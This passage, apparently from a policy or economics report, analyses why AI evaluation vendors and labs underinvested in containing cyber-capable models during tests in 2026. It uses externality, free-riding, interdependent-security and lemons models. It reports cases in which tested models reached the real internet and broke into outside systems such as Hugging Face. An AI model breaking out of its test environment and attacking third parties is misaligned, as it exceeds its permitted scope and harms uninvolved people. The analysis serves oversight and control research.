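| 0.216 (private optimum) | 0.158 | 0.53 | 2.85 | 3.38 |
| 0.900 (social optimum) | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 2.000 | 0.024 | 2.05 | 0.43 | 2.48 |

The vendor in this example spends enough to cut the probability of failure by more than two-thirds, and it stops when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. But at that point another dollar would also save outsiders nine dollars. Spending the socially optimal amount would nearly double the vendor's expected cost, from $0.53 million to $1 million, and the vendor would get nothing in return for the extra protection to outsiders.

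A vendor that set its budget by the 37% rule would not reach the social optimum either. Its own expected loss without containment is $1 million, so the rule would cap its spending at about $370,000.

More spending is not always better, as the last row of the table shows. Even at the social optimum, one programme in twenty fails, so a failure alone does not prove that a vendor spent too little.

Under this formula, the excess risk is inversely proportional to the square root of the vendor's share of the loss. The vendor bears a tenth of the loss, so it fails about 3.2 times as often as it should, rather than ten times. Shifting some of the loss back to the vendor could therefore reduce failures considerably.

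The gap also depends on the kind of containment for sale. Suppose the vendor can only choose whether to buy complete isolation at a fixed price. It would pay up to $1 million, its own expected loss without protection, while isolation would be worth up to $10 million to the vendor and outsiders combined. If isolation cost $3 million, the vendor would refuse and outsiders would remain exposed. If it cost $50,000, the vendor would buy it to protect itself, and outsiders would be safe as well. So externalities explain a vendor's failure to buy expensive protection much better than its failure to buy cheap protection.

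Nobody knows how large outsiders' losses are relative to a vendor's own. For ordinary cybersecurity, Farrow and Szanton (2016) used legal cases in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* to gauge external losses and how much of them the law makes firms pay. Evaluation vendors have no comparable body of cases yet.

### What a vendor already stands to lose

The vendor's $2 million loss covers several harms it can suffer without any action by a court or regulator. The most obvious is the loss of contracts. For a firm with only a few clients, losing one could cost far more than repairing a test environment. A failure also takes up engineers' time, brings bad publicity and worries investors.

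The lab's embarrassment adds to the pressure, because its name is on the AI model that broke into a stranger's database. Politicians can also react quickly. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the breach as an example. A lab that wants to avoid such attention will demand more of its vendors. Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on" when it disclosed its first three incidents.

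These pressures could in principle close most of the gap. Suppose that a failure in the example also costs the vendor $8 million in contracts that go to its rivals. The rivals gain what the vendor loses, so the socially optimal spending stays at $900,000. But a failure now costs the vendor $10 million in total, so it spends $607,000. Its probability of failure drops to 0.071, and the total expected cost is about $2.02 million, close to the minimum of $1.90 million.

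Real penalties are probably weaker, for two reasons. A client can punish only the failures it hears about, and a vendor that expects half of its failures to stay hidden has half as much reason to prevent them. Labs also have few other vendors to switch to.

A lab's embarrassment is also a weak substitute for the outsider's loss because it depends on how much attention a failure attracts. A break-in at a well-known company makes headlines, but when a volunteer who maintains a small software project loses a weekend to one, it may attract no attention, even if the volunteer suffers more relative to what they have.

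### Why outsiders cannot bargain for protection

A famous reply to arguments of this kind comes from Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that people harmed by an externality can often solve the problem by bargaining. One of its examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost and the law is clear about who must pay for the damage, they will put up a fence whenever it costs less than the crops it would save, whichever of them is liable. Liability affects only who pays for the fence.

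The same logic applies to the vendor in the invented example. Raising its spending from $216,000 to $900,000 would leave it about $470,000 worse off, even after counting what it would save by avoiding failures. Outsiders would gain about $1.95 million. They could pay the vendor $1 million for better containment, and both sides would be better off.

Unlike the rancher, who knows whose field is next door, a vendor usually doesn't know whose systems a model might reach. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic could have known to approach the security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's malicious package, and the company had no way to learn about the test while it was taking place.

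The large number of outsiders also makes it hard for them to bargain with the vendor for better containment. Before a test, the expected loss is spread over everyone with a machine on the internet, and each person's share is too small to justify contacting the vendor, let alone negotiating a contract. Anyone who paid for better containment would also protect everyone else for free, so each person would prefer to wait for someone else to pay.

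Some outsiders are easier to identify. A more thorough search would have found the company whose domain matched Irregular's fictional target. Irregular now says it needs to repeat such checks before each run because people keep registering new domains. Large platforms such as GitHub and PyPI are also obvious places for a model to go, and they could negotiate on behalf of many users. GitHub already sets terms of service, which AISI reports that its agents' activity broke. A vendor could agree on test rules with a few such platforms, but that would not protect a small business with a weak password.

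Once harm has happened, the parties can identify each other and settle. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence after the breach, and Hugging Face's chief executive credited OpenAI's cooperation. But unless the vendor or lab running the test expected from the start to have to settle, a later settlement gave it no reason to take precautions beforehand.

Coase also pointed out that both sides contribute to an accident. The farmer could move the crops, and an outsider could use better passwords. Irregular says the website its environment exposed lacked several common security practices, which made it easy for most leading models to exploit. The owner had reason to fix those weaknesses anyway, since criminals could have found them. Still, a vendor that closes one connection protects every outsider, whereas each outsider can protect only its own systems. Anderson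 and Moore cite a long-standing principle in legal theory that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For a leaking test, that will usually be one of the organisations running it.

### The public benefit of evaluations

Evaluations can harm strangers through leaks, but strangers also benefit from the tests themselves. When a vendor finds that an unreleased model can break into company networks, the lab can strengthen its safeguards before criminals get access. The people those criminals would have attacked benefit from the test without paying for it. The lab pays only what the result is worth to the lab, so the market may provide too few evaluations as well as too little containment.

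If strict containment requires a vendor to spend an extra $684,000 and the vendor passes the cost on, some labs will buy fewer tests. Whether the public loses depends on what those tests were worth. In the example, a well-contained programme still costs society $1.90 million in containment and expected damage. Cancelling it is the right decision if its combined benefits to the lab and the public are less than that. If the benefits are greater, cancelling it does harm, because a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

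Containment can also make a test less informative. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because threat scenarios are less realistic without it. In the invented example, better containment saves a total of $1.48 million. If it also made the tests so unrealistic that they lost more than that in value, the public would be better off with weaker containment.

That argument is strongest against complete isolation and much weaker against cheaper measures. A vendor can check every network route before a run, or watch the logs during it, and still learn just as much about the model. Anthropic thinks that explaining in the prompt which systems were in scope would probably have been enough to keep its models off the internet. AISI plans to restrict internet access in its cyber ranges with fine-grained controls meant to preserve realism. Partial access is still risky,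 however, and OpenAI's models escaped through the one connection it had permitted.

The public benefit of testing is a good reason to pay for more evaluations, but a weaker reason to excuse vendors from paying for the leaks they cause, because having to pay gives them a reason to look for the containment measures that reduce realism the least. A government that values the tests can subsidise them directly.

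### Weak incentives or an unfamiliar risk

The 2026 record only partly fits this theory. AISI and OpenAI's in-house team also had containment failures, although neither was selling evaluations. These two cases count against the idea that evaluators fail because they cut corners for profit.

Any organisation that runs a dangerous test puts other people's property at risk, whether or not it charges a fee. OpenAI did not own Hugging Face's servers, and AISI's staff were not the ones who had to fend off malicious code in somebody else's software project. A public body may care more about strangers than a company does, but it also has budgets and deadlines, and the people it might harm are just as hard to identify.

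A better objection is that the evaluators did not understand the risk. The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model knows its own vulnerability, although they admit that there is no simple way to estimate it. Irregular did not know that its test network was open, and a vendor in that position cannot weigh the cost of a leak against the cost of preventing it.

Spending figures alone are not enough to tell whether a vendor spends too little because it bears only part of the loss or because it underestimates the risk. Suppose that a vendor has to pay the full $20 million for any failure but believes that the probability of failure without containment is 0.05, when it is really 0.5. It expects to lose $1 million if it does nothing, exactly as in the original example, so it again spends $216,000 and again fails with a probability of 0.158. The two problems also make each other worse. If the same vendor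 bore only its own $2 million, it would spend nothing.

There is good evidence that ignorance played a large part. AISI relied on a judgment about internet access that it had made for earlier models, and it saw no clear need to tell safety-trained models to leave real people alone. Anthropic writes that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

But the evaluators all knew that a leak was possible and had tools to guard against it. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all of its other evaluations. Irregular normally checked fictional company names against real ones, which suggests it had some idea that a model might confuse them. It also believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. The evaluators seem to have misjudged how likely a leak had become and how much damage a newer model could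 do with one.

An engineer can test in a few minutes whether a single machine reaches the internet, and checking even a large environment should not need a huge budget. Irregular's own interest in keeping its clients would have justified the expense, so weak concern for outsiders cannot be the whole explanation for an unchecked connection. Haste may be another part, because Irregular works to short deadlines and a check keeps the client waiting longer, in addition to the expense of an engineer's wages.

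Ignorance also depends partly on incentives, because finding out about a risk costs money. Anthropic began its large-scale search only after OpenAI's disclosure had shown what such a search might find. An organisation that expected to pay for outsiders' losses would have had more reason to look earlier. Better incentives might have reduced the ignorance, but they could not have guaranteed that anyone would think of the right question.

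Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the explanations apart:

- Internal records from before July 2026 could settle a good deal. If staff asked for live monitoring and managers refused because of cost or deadlines, weak incentives are the better explanation. If nobody raised the possibility, ignorance is.
- A breakdown of security budgets would show whether vendors protected their clients better than they protected strangers. A vendor that carefully monitored its network for theft of a lab's model, but not for attacks by that model, had the necessary skills and chose where to use them.
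- Vendors' behaviour after the disclosures is informative if one follows it for long enough. Ignorance predicts a lasting improvement, including at vendors whose clients never complained. Weak incentives predict an improvement that fades as attention moves elsewhere, or that is concentrated on whatever clients can inspect.
- A comparison of testers that know the same facts but face different losses would be the cleanest test, though the field may be too small to provide one.

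Some of the internal evidence may come from METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its own incident. Neither review would necessarily show how Irregular set its budget or what its engineers knew.

Irregular and AISI both tightened their controls within months, but they could have done so because they had just learned about a risk or because they had just been embarrassed in public. The early repairs therefore do not settle whether ignorance caused the failures. Later failures will be easier to interpret because every vendor now knows that a model can escape through an open connection. A vendor that leaves another one unchecked in 2027 will find it much harder to blame ignorance.

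## How shared responsibility weakens containment

A vendor rarely has sole control over a test's containment. The lab writes the prompt, supplies the model and can inspect the network before the test begins. Both companies lose something if the model escapes, so both have a reason to prevent it, but each can also save money by leaving the work to the other.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways people's efforts can combine. If everyone works on one wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If the wall's height varies, the city is only as safe as the lowest part, which makes it a weakest-link problem. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters, a case Varian calls "best shot".

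In the model, each party chooses its effort, x, to maximise

P(F) × v − c × x

where v is what the party gains if the system works, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and P is the probability that the system works. F is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the parties' efforts, depending on the case.

When security depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, does all the work. It wants more security than the others do, and once it has provided that much, nobody else gains enough from adding more. The total is still too low, because that party counts only its own benefit. It may also be the wrong party to do the work, since a company with a lot to lose will act even when another could do the job more cheaply. Best-shot tasks lead to the same results.

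When containment depends on the weakest link, any effort above the lowest is wasted, so each party does no more than it expects of the others. The party with the lowest v/c sets the upper limit on effort. Identical parties can reach the level that is best for all of them, but Varian counts only the benefits to the parties who share the work. A lab and a vendor can therefore agree on a level of isolation that is too low for outsiders.

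Containment involves all three cases. Reviewing transcripts is close to a total-effort problem, because an hour of reading finds about as many problems whichever company pays for it. Network isolation is a weakest-link problem. One open route exposes a test network even if fifty others are closed, and a lab with three vendors is exposed through the worst of them. Looking for an open connection before a run is mostly a best-shot problem. An engineer from either company can find the connection by reaching the internet from a test machine, and a second engineer helps only if the first misses it.

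### Two companies that could each check

An invented example shows what can go wrong with such a check. Suppose a vendor's test environment has a 10% chance of a misconfiguration that leaves it open to the internet. The lab and the vendor can each run a check that costs $200,000 and catches 90% of misconfigurations. The two checks are independent. If a misconfiguration gets through, the lab and the vendor each lose $5 million.

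Each company's expected cost, in millions of dollars, depends on what both of them do:

| | Vendor checks | Vendor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab checks | Lab 0.205, vendor 0.205 | Lab 0.25, vendor 0.05 |
| Lab skips | Lab 0.05, vendor 0.25 | Lab 0.50, vendor 0.50 |

Running a check lowers the lab's expected cost from $500,000 to $250,000 if the vendor skips its own check, but raises it from $50,000 to $205,000 if the vendor runs one. The vendor is in the same position, so each company wants to check only if it expects the other not to.

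The game has two stable outcomes, and in each, one company always checks and the other never does. If nothing settles which company checks, each has to guess what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both guess, each company checks at random, just often enough to make the other indifferent between checking and skipping. The lab's check saves it $450,000 if the vendor has skipped and $45,000 if the vendor has checked, so the lab breaks even on checking when the vendor checks about 62% of the time. Both companies then skip in about 15% of evaluations.

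Now suppose that a misconfiguration that gets through also costs outsiders $90 million.

| Who checks | Chance that a misconfiguration gets through | Cost to lab and vendor together ($m) | Cost including outsiders ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Each company 62% of the time | 2% | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| One company, always | 1% | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Both companies, always | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.50 |

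Guessing doubles the risk compared with one reliable checker, and it costs the two companies more. They would agree to one check but not to a second, which would cost $200,000 and save them only $90,000 between them. The second check would also save outsiders $810,000, so both checks are worth their cost when everyone's losses are counted.

Adding another organisation can weaken containment. If a third checker with the same costs and losses joined the example and all three had to guess whether the others would check, each would check only 37% of the time, and the chance of a misconfiguration getting through would rise from 2% to 3%. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) finds the same effect in a model of a team that guards a system and whose members are all punished if an error gets past everyone. Each member makes less effort as the team grows. Adding members makes the system more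 reliable only if a 1% rise in a member's chance of missing an error cuts the marginal cost of monitoring by more than 1%.

In its account of its first three incidents, Anthropic writes that measures "on both our side and our partner's" could have prevented them or made them less likely. So, as in the example, two parties could have checked for the open connection, and neither found it in time.

Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests a mistaken belief more than a calculated gamble. In the example, the lab stops checking once it thinks the vendor is more than 62% likely to check, so it needs only moderate confidence in the vendor. If both companies are that confident and both are wrong, nobody checks, and the risk is 10% instead of 2%. However, neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said that it skipped a check because it was relying on the other, and neither may have seen the need for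 one.

The two companies may also have disagreed about what a check should find. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the labs and Irregular "weren't fully aligned" on testing procedures and safeguards. According to this source, the two sides had different expectations of how the evaluations would run, and the evaluations typically had internet access. An engineer who believes that a connection is supposed to be open will approve it on finding it open, so extra checks of that kind add cost without making anyone safer.

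### When one lab's risk depends on another's

Labs also depend on each other. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on what other firms do. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen those that arrive from other airlines' flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the plane in London via Frankfurt.

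Suppose there are two airlines and an explosion costs an airline L. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a probability q of passing one to its rival. Screening costs c and removes only the risk from the airline's own bags.

If the rival screens, the airline gains from screening whenever c < pL. If the rival does not, the condition is stricter:

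c < pL(1 − q)

The benefit shrinks because the rival's bag may destroy the plane anyway, and in that case screening the airline's own bags has saved nothing.

In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185. Screening reduces an airline's expected loss by 200 if its rival screens and by 180 if its rival does not. Because screening costs 185, each airline wants to screen only if the other does. Either both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each.

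Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a virus on one computer can spread to every machine on the network. In the virus version of the model, a firm surrounded by n − 1 unprotected firms gains from investing only if c < pL(1 − q)^(n−1). With enough unprotected neighbours, almost no investment is worthwhile.

Labs that run dangerous tests may be in a similar position, even if they use different vendors. One lab's failure can lead to a law that binds all of them or make the public less willing to tolerate such tests. The AI Kill Switch Act came after a failure at OpenAI alone, so even careful labs have reason to worry about carelessness at other labs.

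In a hypothetical example, a serious failure would cost each of four labs $10 million, p and q are again 0.2 and 0.1, and securing its own tests costs a lab $1.5 million. If none of the other three labs invests, the benefit to a lab of doing so is $1.458 million, which is less than the cost, so it does not invest. If one other lab invests, the benefit rises to $1.62 million, which exceeds the cost. A single lab that goes first therefore leads the other three to invest, an effect economists call tipping. The first lab would lose $42,000 if nobody followed, but once all four have invested, each lab's expected cost falls from about $4.2 million to $1.5 million.

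At a cost of $1.7 million, two labs would have to invest in security before the rest followed. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) describes the smallest group that can tip the rest into investing and shows that no other way of tipping them is cheaper. A government or an industry body may therefore need to persuade only one or two large labs.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could do the persuading. The airlines' association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that do not. The Frontier Model Forum could ask its members to use only vendors that meet an agreed standard. But if the cost in this example were above $2 million, tipping would be impossible, because no lab would invest even if all the others had.

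### When several labs use one vendor

Tipping works because one firm's investment makes another's more worthwhile. Vetting a shared vendor has the opposite effect, since one lab's inspection can replace another's. Suppose an inspection costs $600,000 and would save each of four client labs $400,000 in expected losses. It would save them $1.6 million in total, but no lab would pay for it alone. If the inspection cost $300,000, any one lab would gain by paying for it, but each would prefer to wait for another to do so. These figures exclude the benefit to outsiders.

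The events of July 2026 show that one lab's search can be valuable to its competitors. At least two labs, and perhaps three, seem to have learned of break-ins by their own models because a competitor had searched. Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's case two days after Anthropic had reported the open connection. Irregular also told Meta about Meta's case, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese technology news page 凤凰网科技 in *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, which suggests that Google may have learned of its May incidents then too.

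As far as anyone has disclosed, none of the four clients had reported the fault before Anthropic's search. Having more clients did not mean more people were looking for it.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four labs separately losing control of their models would be a matter of capability. The supplier explanation fairly describes how the models got online, but it explains less about why they attacked once there. It also means the four labs, as customers, share the failure with the supplier.

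Using several vendors would not necessarily be safer. Few organisations can do this kind of testing, so labs that insisted on separate vendors might have to hire less capable ones.

A shared vendor can also spread the fixed costs of security. Suppose a live monitoring system costs $2 million a year and is worth $700,000 to each lab. No lab would buy one alone, but a vendor with four clients could charge each $500,000. The vendor's engineers would also see more attempted escapes, so they would learn to recognize them faster.

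Repairs are also quicker with a shared vendor. A single fix, like the same-day one EconoTimes reported at Irregular, could protect every client that used the affected set-up, whereas four vendors that had made the same mistake would each have to discover it.

Concentration makes failures happen together. If four labs use separate vendors, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one lab is affected is about 19%. If they share one such vendor, that chance falls to 5%, but a flaw affects all four labs at once. The average number of affected labs is 0.2 in both cases. A shared vendor is therefore safer on average only if it uses its larger revenue to reduce the chance of a flaw.

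Whether the clustering of failures matters depends on the harm. If one leak is enough to provoke a ban on testing, clustering is better because leaks happen on fewer occasions. If the worst outcome is that every lab loses its tester in the same week and releases models without proper tests, separate vendors are better. Clustered failures may also hurt outsiders more, since models from several labs can attack the same small company, as Irregular's account implies they did.

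### What a contract can settle

A contract can name the company responsible for each check. In the two-checker example, naming one company reduces the chance of a misconfiguration getting through from 2% to 1% and saves the two companies about $144,000 in total. They can also assign each check to whichever company can do it more cheaply. For network isolation, that will often be the vendor, since it built the network, while the lab may be better placed to interpret its own model's behaviour.

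In October 2026, the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices that a lab and a vendor can divide between them. They include technical controls, monitoring, checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and verifying containment before a restart. The document addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which covers both the lab and the vendor. Unless a contract assigns these tasks, each company can assume that the other is handling a given one.

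The contract should also state the expected result of each check. It could require every attempt to reach an outside address to fail, or list the few addresses that a model may reach. Either clause leaves much less room for misunderstanding than "The vendor will check the network," which would not have resolved a disagreement about whether the internet was meant to be available.

A promise to check is less useful if the lab cannot tell whether the vendor kept it. If the check costs $200,000, the vendor in the example would run it without a promise, because it expects to save $450,000. If the check costs $500,000, the vendor would be tempted to skip it, even though it would save the two companies a combined $900,000. The lab could pay part of the cost and ask for the test logs as proof. The lab could also use the logs to see when it needs to run a check itself. But a vendor that expects this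 might deliberately leave the work to the lab, a possibility Varian describes when one party acts first and the other can see what it did.

Clear allocation of responsibility cannot help much with risks neither company has thought of. A clause about open connections would not have stopped OpenAI's models from exploiting an unknown flaw in a connection OpenAI had approved. One lab's contract also cannot make its competitors help pay for vetting a vendor they all use, although labs could agree to commission a joint inspection. How the lab and the vendor divide any damages is a separate matter that affects how much each cares about doing its share.

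Contracts also exclude outsiders, who have the most to lose. In the example, even a lab and a vendor that bargain perfectly will stop at one check, because the outsiders who would ask for a second have no part in the bargaining.

Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good way for a lab to avoid guessing whether its vendor will check, but on its own it could weaken the vendor's effort. In the example, a vendor that knows the lab will always check saves $155,000 by skipping its own check, which leaves one check and a 1% risk. To get both checks, the lab must do its own and insist on the vendor's. Anthropic's new requirements for outside testers may have that effect if it enforces them.

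Nobody outside the two companies has to confirm that either check took place. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*, Anthropic restarted its external cyber evaluations about a month after suspending them, with extra safeguards that it had not explained in detail. Anthropic itself decided when to restart, and no independent regulator checks whether such test environments are safe.

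## When customers cannot see how good containment is

A lab that commissions a cyber evaluation gets back scores, transcripts and a report. It can see whether the work arrived on time and whether the scenarios looked realistic. None of this shows whether the network was isolated, so the lab learns little about containment unless it checks. Clients may therefore not pay extra for a vendor that spends heavily on isolation.

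George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the standard account of such markets. Akerlof wanted to explain why a new car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom. An owner gradually learns whether a car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. Lemons then make up a larger share of the cars for sale, and buyers offer less.

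In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so the average car is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, and buyers refuse to pay p. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then refuse to sell.

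In 2001, Anderson used the model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) gives the example of antivirus software users who can't judge quality and so might as well buy the $10 product as the better one at $20. Anderson thought the problem was worse when the people who judge a product are not the ones who suffer when it fails, as with managers who knowingly buy poor products from big-name suppliers because nobody will fire them for it. In a cyber evaluation, the lab judges the vendor, but outsiders suffer much of the harm if containment fails.

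### Careful and careless vendors at one price

Suppose a careful vendor spends $3.0 million on a contract and a careless one spends $2.3 million. Labs value careful work at $3.2 million and careless work at $2.4 million. (These figures are invented.) If labs can tell the two apart, careful vendors win the business, because a lab and a careful vendor have $200,000 to share, compared with $100,000 for a lab and a careless vendor.

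If labs can't tell them apart, they will pay at most what the work is worth on average. In millions of dollars, that is

2.4 + 0.8s

where s is the share of vendors that are careful. A careful vendor covers its costs only if this comes to at least 3.0, so s must be at least three quarters. Below that, careful vendors start to leave, the average gets worse, and the price keeps falling until only careless vendors remain, charging between $2.3 million and $2.4 million.

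The threshold is lower when care costs less. If a careful vendor spent only $2.6 million on care, it could stay in business with careful vendors making up as little as a quarter of the market. Hidden quality, like the externality, discourages expensive precautions more than cheap ones.

Even when most vendors are careful, each careful vendor has an incentive to become careless. If nine in ten are careful, labs would pay up to $3.12 million for a contract. At that price, a careful vendor makes $120,000 on the contract and a careless one makes $820,000.

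### Which vendor is careful, and whether it was careful this time

That temptation is a different problem from the one Akerlof described. His cars are good or bad before anyone bargains over them, and economists call the buyer's ignorance of their quality hidden information, or hidden type. The temptation is a problem of hidden action, which concerns what the seller does after the deal and is the source of moral hazard. A lab faces both problems, since it may not know which vendors are careful or whether a careful vendor took care on a particular run.

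A lab can learn about a vendor's type before signing by asking for references, visiting, or relying on a certificate. None of these shows what happened on a particular run. A client that asked Irregular about its procedures would have heard, truthfully, that it checked its fictional company names, but would not have learned about the name the checks missed.

Evidence about hidden action has to come from the run itself, such as a log showing that every attempt to reach an outside address failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) moves toward this by asking outside testers to verify that their environments are isolated before every evaluation, and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. By default, the only outside connection allowed is to the model.

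### Paying for speed and realism

Hidden action does more damage when the same people also do work that the customer can see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. The paper shows when opponents are right that teachers will drop whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

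In the main version of the model, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other, so the worker puts each hour where it pays best. A vendor would therefore divide its time between visible work and containment only if both paid the same per hour. A lab that can't observe containment can't pay for it by the hour, so an hour of containment earns the vendor close to nothing. Raising the pay for visible work then makes matters worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a reward for one activity becomes less desirable the harder it is to measure other activities that compete for the same time, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well.

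Speed is easy for a lab to measure, and Irregular's usual turnaround is only 48 to 72 hours. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently, outside testers often worked on the final version of a model shortly before its release, which helps explain the hurry. Suppose a thorough check of every network route takes six hours, a tenth of a 60-hour job. The lab probably won't notice if the check is missing, but it will notice if the report arrives six hours late.

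The lab can also judge realism by reading the scenarios and transcripts. A vendor that competes on realism has a reason to leave more of the internet accessible, and the lab sees the benefit more readily than the risk. This can't directly explain the open connection at Irregular, which the company says was an accident. No one has published the terms on which labs pay Irregular, but even a vendor on a flat fee hopes for the next contract, and a client that remembers late reports better than unlogged checks rewards speed, even if unintentionally.

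Holmstrom and Milgrom point to two other solutions. A customer can forbid conduct that it can't tie payment to, as Anthropic does with its default ban on internet access. Or an employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. For a vendor, this would mean giving the isolation check to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline. Irregular's new internal team for challenging its assumptions about containment could do this check, if it has the power to hold up a job.

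### When reputation is enough

Labs buy repeatedly from the same vendors, so a vendor that cheats can lose future sales. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less. Klein and Leffler (1981) asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* when that threat is enough to make a seller keep its promise without a court to enforce it. A seller whose price only just covers its costs loses nothing when customers leave, so it will cheat even if all of them find out at once. A seller keeps its promise only if its price is high enough that the future profits it would lose exceed what it saves by cheating.

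The economist Carl Shapiro calculated how high. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, describes the extra that customers pay as both a deterrent to cutting quality and a repayment for building up a good name. The working paper behind it, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price as

p = c + r(c − c₀)

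where c is the cost of the promised quality, c₀ is the cost of the lowest quality, and r is the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. In the invented example, c − c₀ is $700,000. With one contract a month and interest at 1% a month, the premium is only $7,000. Labs would pay up to $100,000, because at a higher premium they would do better to buy careless work at cost.

The formula assumes that customers discover poor quality by the next sale. Shapiro's paper also covers slower customers. If they notice after n sales, r becomes (1 + r)ⁿ − 1. If they notice each time only with probability d, it becomes r/d. These changes matter a good deal for a vendor:

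| How careless work comes to light | Premium needed to keep the vendor careful |
|---|---|
| Always, by the next contract | $7,000 |
| Always, but after seven months | About $50,000 |
| With a 20% chance on each contract | $35,000 |
| With a 5% chance on each contract | $140,000 |

Anthropic took roughly seven months to find the January break-in. In this example, a delay of that length would not by itself stop reputation from deterring the vendor, because the vendor still expects to be caught eventually. But if the chance of ever being caught falls below 7% per contract, the premium needed to deter the vendor exceeds the $100,000 that labs are willing to pay. A vendor that cares less about the distant future is harder to deter. At a discount rate of 3% a month, which might suit a young company unsure of surviving the year, even the seven-month delay requires a premium of about $160,000.

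Careless containment is discovered only if a model escapes, someone notices, and the escape is traced to the vendor. Models escaped from Irregular's environments repeatedly over six months before any client is known to have raised the alarm, so Irregular seems to have kept its reputation more because detection was poor than because escapes were rare.

Klein and Leffler also assume that every customer hears about every deception. But evaluation contracts are confidential, and Google did not disclose its May break-ins until September. If only one of a vendor's four equal clients discovers a deception and tells nobody, the vendor risks only a quarter of its future premiums. The premium must then be four times as large, which raises it from $35,000 to $140,000 when the chance of detection is 20%.

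Because there are few rival vendors, a lab's threat to leave is weaker, but a vendor can also charge well above its costs. This gives the vendor the profits that, according to Klein and Leffler, it must fear losing.

### How well the label fits

In a lemons market, sellers know something that buyers don't. The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) objects to Anderson's argument on the grounds that people who sell security are as ill-informed as those who buy it, and calls the result a "Market for Silver Bullets". It also quotes Forrester research for Microsoft and RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of its spending or number of incidents. The post acknowledges that this doesn't settle which description of the market is right.

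By Anthropic's account, Irregular didn't know that its network was open, so it resembles a seller who can't see the flaws in its own product more than a dishonest car dealer. Some of the information imbalance that Akerlof described still remains, because a vendor usually knows more than its clients about how much checking it does, even if it can't say what more checking would have found.

Labs are also unusual buyers because they employ security specialists, buy the same service repeatedly, and could ask to test the network themselves. When Anthropic looked, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day. Such buyers don't know how good the containment is mainly because they haven't inspected it.

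Little evidence exists on how labs vetted evaluation vendors before July 2026. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January, called the standards for working with outside assessors "nascent". The most revealing source is Anthropic's August account of its own security work. In April the company began a large effort to harden its defences, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, and mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. During this effort, its models ran on a vendor's machines that were open to the internet.

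Labs paid attention to their suppliers when the labs or their customers were at risk. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos without permission, apparently through the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic investigated. OpenAI had earlier dropped the analytics company Mixpanel after a breach exposed information about developers using OpenAI's services, and TechPlugged reported that OpenAI was widening its security reviews of vendors and raising its requirements. Yet OpenAI learned of the open connection at Irregular only when Irregular notified it on 29 July. Two episodes don't establish a pattern, and OpenAI's reviews may never have covered evaluators. Still, these events are consistent with labs inspecting suppliers mainly for risks to the labs themselves.

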